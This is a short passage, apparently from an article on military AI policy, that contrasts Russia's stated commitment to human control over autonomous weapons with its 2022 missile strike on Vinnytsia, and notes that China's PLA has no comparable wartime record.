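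Russia's example shows that a published commitment can have little effect on what a military does. Russia has told the UN that it supports human control over autonomous weapons, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. It also says strict compliance with the law of war is its priority. In July 2022 it fired what it called high-precision missiles at the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia, claiming to have hit a meeting of military officials. Bode and colleagues report that the missiles struck a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians. The PLA hasn't fought a war since it began buying AI, so nobody can yet compare its promises with its wartime conduct in the same way.
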